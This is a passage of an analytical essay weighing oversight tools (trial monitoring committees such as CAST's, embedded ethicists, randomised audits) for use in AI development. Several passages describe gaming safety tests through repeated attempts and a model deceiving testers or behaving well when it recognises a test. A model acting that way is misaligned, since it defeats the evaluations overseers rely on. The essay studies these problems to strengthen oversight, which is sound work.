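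The rule only guides the committee's judgement. RESTART's committee must also believe that the evidence would change how doctors treat future patients. The newborn health trial uses a similar threshold, the Peto-Haybittle rule, but its committee also weighs benefits against risks and considers the results of other studies.

The same arithmetic applies when AI companies test a model repeatedly, and a company that wants a pass can exploit it. Suppose an unsafe model fails a safety test 95% of the time. If the company may try five times with fresh questions and report the best result, the model has a 23% chance of passing at least once. A rule written in advance would set how many attempts count and how to mark a refusal. The team in the pathogen example marked refusals wrongly.

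### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a monitoring committee finding serious harm. In the late 1980s, the trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely because it seemed reasonable that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths.

In April 1989 the trial stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the advice of its monitoring board. Echt and colleagues published the full figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The difference is about four standard errors, which would have comfortably exceeded RESTART's threshold.

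The board is more likely than any of the AI evaluators to have changed the outcome, because almost nobody else could have noticed the problem. Doctors whose patients died had little reason to suspect the drug, since heart attack survivors often die and the doctors did not know which patients were taking it. Without the board, the trial would presumably have run to its planned end and found the same harm after more deaths.

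CAST is still only one case. It shows what a committee can do, but not how often committees save lives or stop a trial that should have continued. Researchers don't randomly assign trials to run with or without a committee, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let them.

Some evidence suggests that stopping a trial early can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same questions that did not stop early. Reported benefits were larger in the trials that stopped early. Given the average difference, a treatment that cuts deaths by 20% in the completed trials would appear to cut them by about 43% in the trials that stopped early.

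This happens because a trial is most likely to stop early when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. The comparison probably overstates the problem a little, because removing the lucky trials leaves the unlucky ones in the other group. But an organisation that stops testing as soon as it likes the result will tend to be too optimistic, as would an AI company that ended its safety tests after the first reassuring result.

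### A monitoring committee for AI

A monitoring committee is well suited to secret research because it needs to disclose very little. A company could let three outsiders see the results of its dangerous-capability tests while a model was in training and advise its board each month on whether to continue. The security officer would need to vet only those three people and would have almost nothing to redact. The public would learn only that the committee existed, what rule it applied and what it had advised, which is still more than it usually learns about a model in training.

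The committee would do best where the AI research resembles a clinical trial, with a comparison group, a countable outcome and a clear reason to stop. For example, a company might test whether a model helps beginners plan dangerous laboratory work by giving half of its volunteers the model and the other half only a search engine. The committee could compare the groups' scores as they came in and stop the study before more volunteers learned something hazardous.

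An ordinary training run is harder to monitor than a clinical trial because it has no placebo group. If a model starts to deceive its testers, the committee cannot compare it with an otherwise identical model that did not have the same training. The committee would need a threshold based on the tests alone, and nobody yet knows what score on a deception test corresponds to a real danger. Dangerous behaviour is also harder to count than deaths were in CAST, because a model may behave well in a test when it recognises that it is being tested.

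The committee would also need honest data. In a trial, the statistician who prepares the analyses has professional duties to the committee, and the sponsor does not control the patients' records. An AI company generates, stores and selects all the records itself. In the Hugging Face inquiry, only a deliberate test revealed how many of OpenAI's transcripts were missing, and a committee that met one afternoon a month would be unlikely to notice such a gap.

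### Ethicists in the laboratory

Some ethicists and social scientists work alongside researchers. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University and his colleagues developed a method for doing this, called socio-technical integration research, which researchers have since used in fields from nanotechnology to AI. A social scientist visits a laboratory for about 12 weeks and regularly asks a researcher about an upcoming decision. They discuss the decision, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives and the likely consequences of each. The social scientist is supposed to ask questions without suggesting answers.

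In the pathogen example, the visitor might ask the team leader how he planned to mark the answers. The team leader might then realise that a refusal differs from a wrong answer and give refusals their own category. That would be better than an observer finding the mistake afterwards. But if the team leader did not see the problem, the visitor could not point it out without breaking the method's rules.

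In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) used the method with five early-career researchers on a large German COVID-19 project, a fairly typical number for such a study. One dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four answered the same interview questions before and after 12 weekly conversations. The study had no comparison group that did the interviews without the conversations.

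All four became more willing to explain their work to the public. One had complained at the start that outreach would take time away from the laboratory, but by the last week said they would "absolutely" join the institute's open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues present this as a move from reflection to action, but joining was still only a plan. The researcher also credited "very nice reflections from the public", and might have received the same encouragement without the weekly conversations.

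Two changes came closer to altering the research itself. One researcher looked for ways to make a product cheaper, and another moved project money within their own group. Budgets and design records could confirm such changes, which makes them better evidence than a more positive answer in an interview. But young researchers learn a lot in three months, and the conversations may only have recorded decisions they would have made anyway.

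Yaddanapudi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the exercises "documented, and in some cases stimulated" changes, and they acknowledge that the effect of the method is hard to separate from professional development. They also warn that the visitor may steer the questions towards topics where reflection seems likely. In this study the visitor also analysed the conversations. The participants checked her interpretations, which guards against misquotation but not against participants telling a friendly colleague what she hoped to hear.

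A related approach, embedded ethics, puts a trained ethicist on the team and allows them to argue for a position. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for medical AI, says that ethicists should state which ethical theory they are applying and why it suits the project, and notes that AI ethics has no standard method. The ethicists in *Embedded Ethics in Practice* attend regular team meetings and work alongside the developers in person when they can. Practitioners report that the approach has been "particularly productive in encouraging sensitivity to newfound concerns", which is welcome but doesn't necessarily change the experiments.

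Some of these arrangements have lasted much longer than 12 weeks. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* mentions a neurotechnology centre that had its own ethics team for ten years. A record that long could show whether the centre changed its projects after the team objected.

*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, a review by ethicists working inside a European cancer project, argues for the embedded role but also warns that an ethicist so close to the research may not ask more fundamental questions, such as those about the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. DeepMind Health's reviewers, who did not work on its projects, did raise such questions about Google.

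A large AI company could run a much better study fairly cheaply. It could have 20 research teams each record the experiments they planned for the next three months. Ten teams, chosen at random, would then work with an ethicist. Afterwards, reviewers who did not know which teams had worked with an ethicist would compare each team's plans with what it did and judge whether any changes had made the work safer. Twenty teams would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

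Secrecy would make such a study harder to publish. Yaddanapudi and colleagues protected their participants by removing details such as gender and specialism, but this may not be enough to hide someone's identity in an AI company where only three people work on a system. The company would also want to redact the decisions. If it agreed to publish the number and type of changes, without the technical details, outsiders would still get most of what they need.

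### Ranking the evidence

The Gujarat audit trial provides the strongest evidence. Because the researchers assigned plants at random and repeated the measurements, they could show that the new system made reports more honest without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Their evidence that it also reduced pollution is good, though less certain. They could not show which part of the system produced these effects.

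Monitoring committees have the second-strongest evidence. CAST's figures leave little doubt that the two drugs were deadly, and because the interim results were secret, probably no one else would have stopped the trial when the board did. But a single success cannot show the average effect of having a committee.

The studies of ethicists in laboratories provide much weaker evidence than the studies of pollution audits and clinical trials. They can show that some researchers describe their work differently after three months of structured conversation, and they identify decisions that may have changed. They cannot show that the conversations caused either change, because they had four participants, no comparison group and mostly self-reported results.

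An AI company might reasonably try these measures in a different order. It could appoint a monitoring committee or place an ethicist in a team within a few weeks, but random assignment of an auditor is credible only if someone outside the company makes the draw and can enforce the result.
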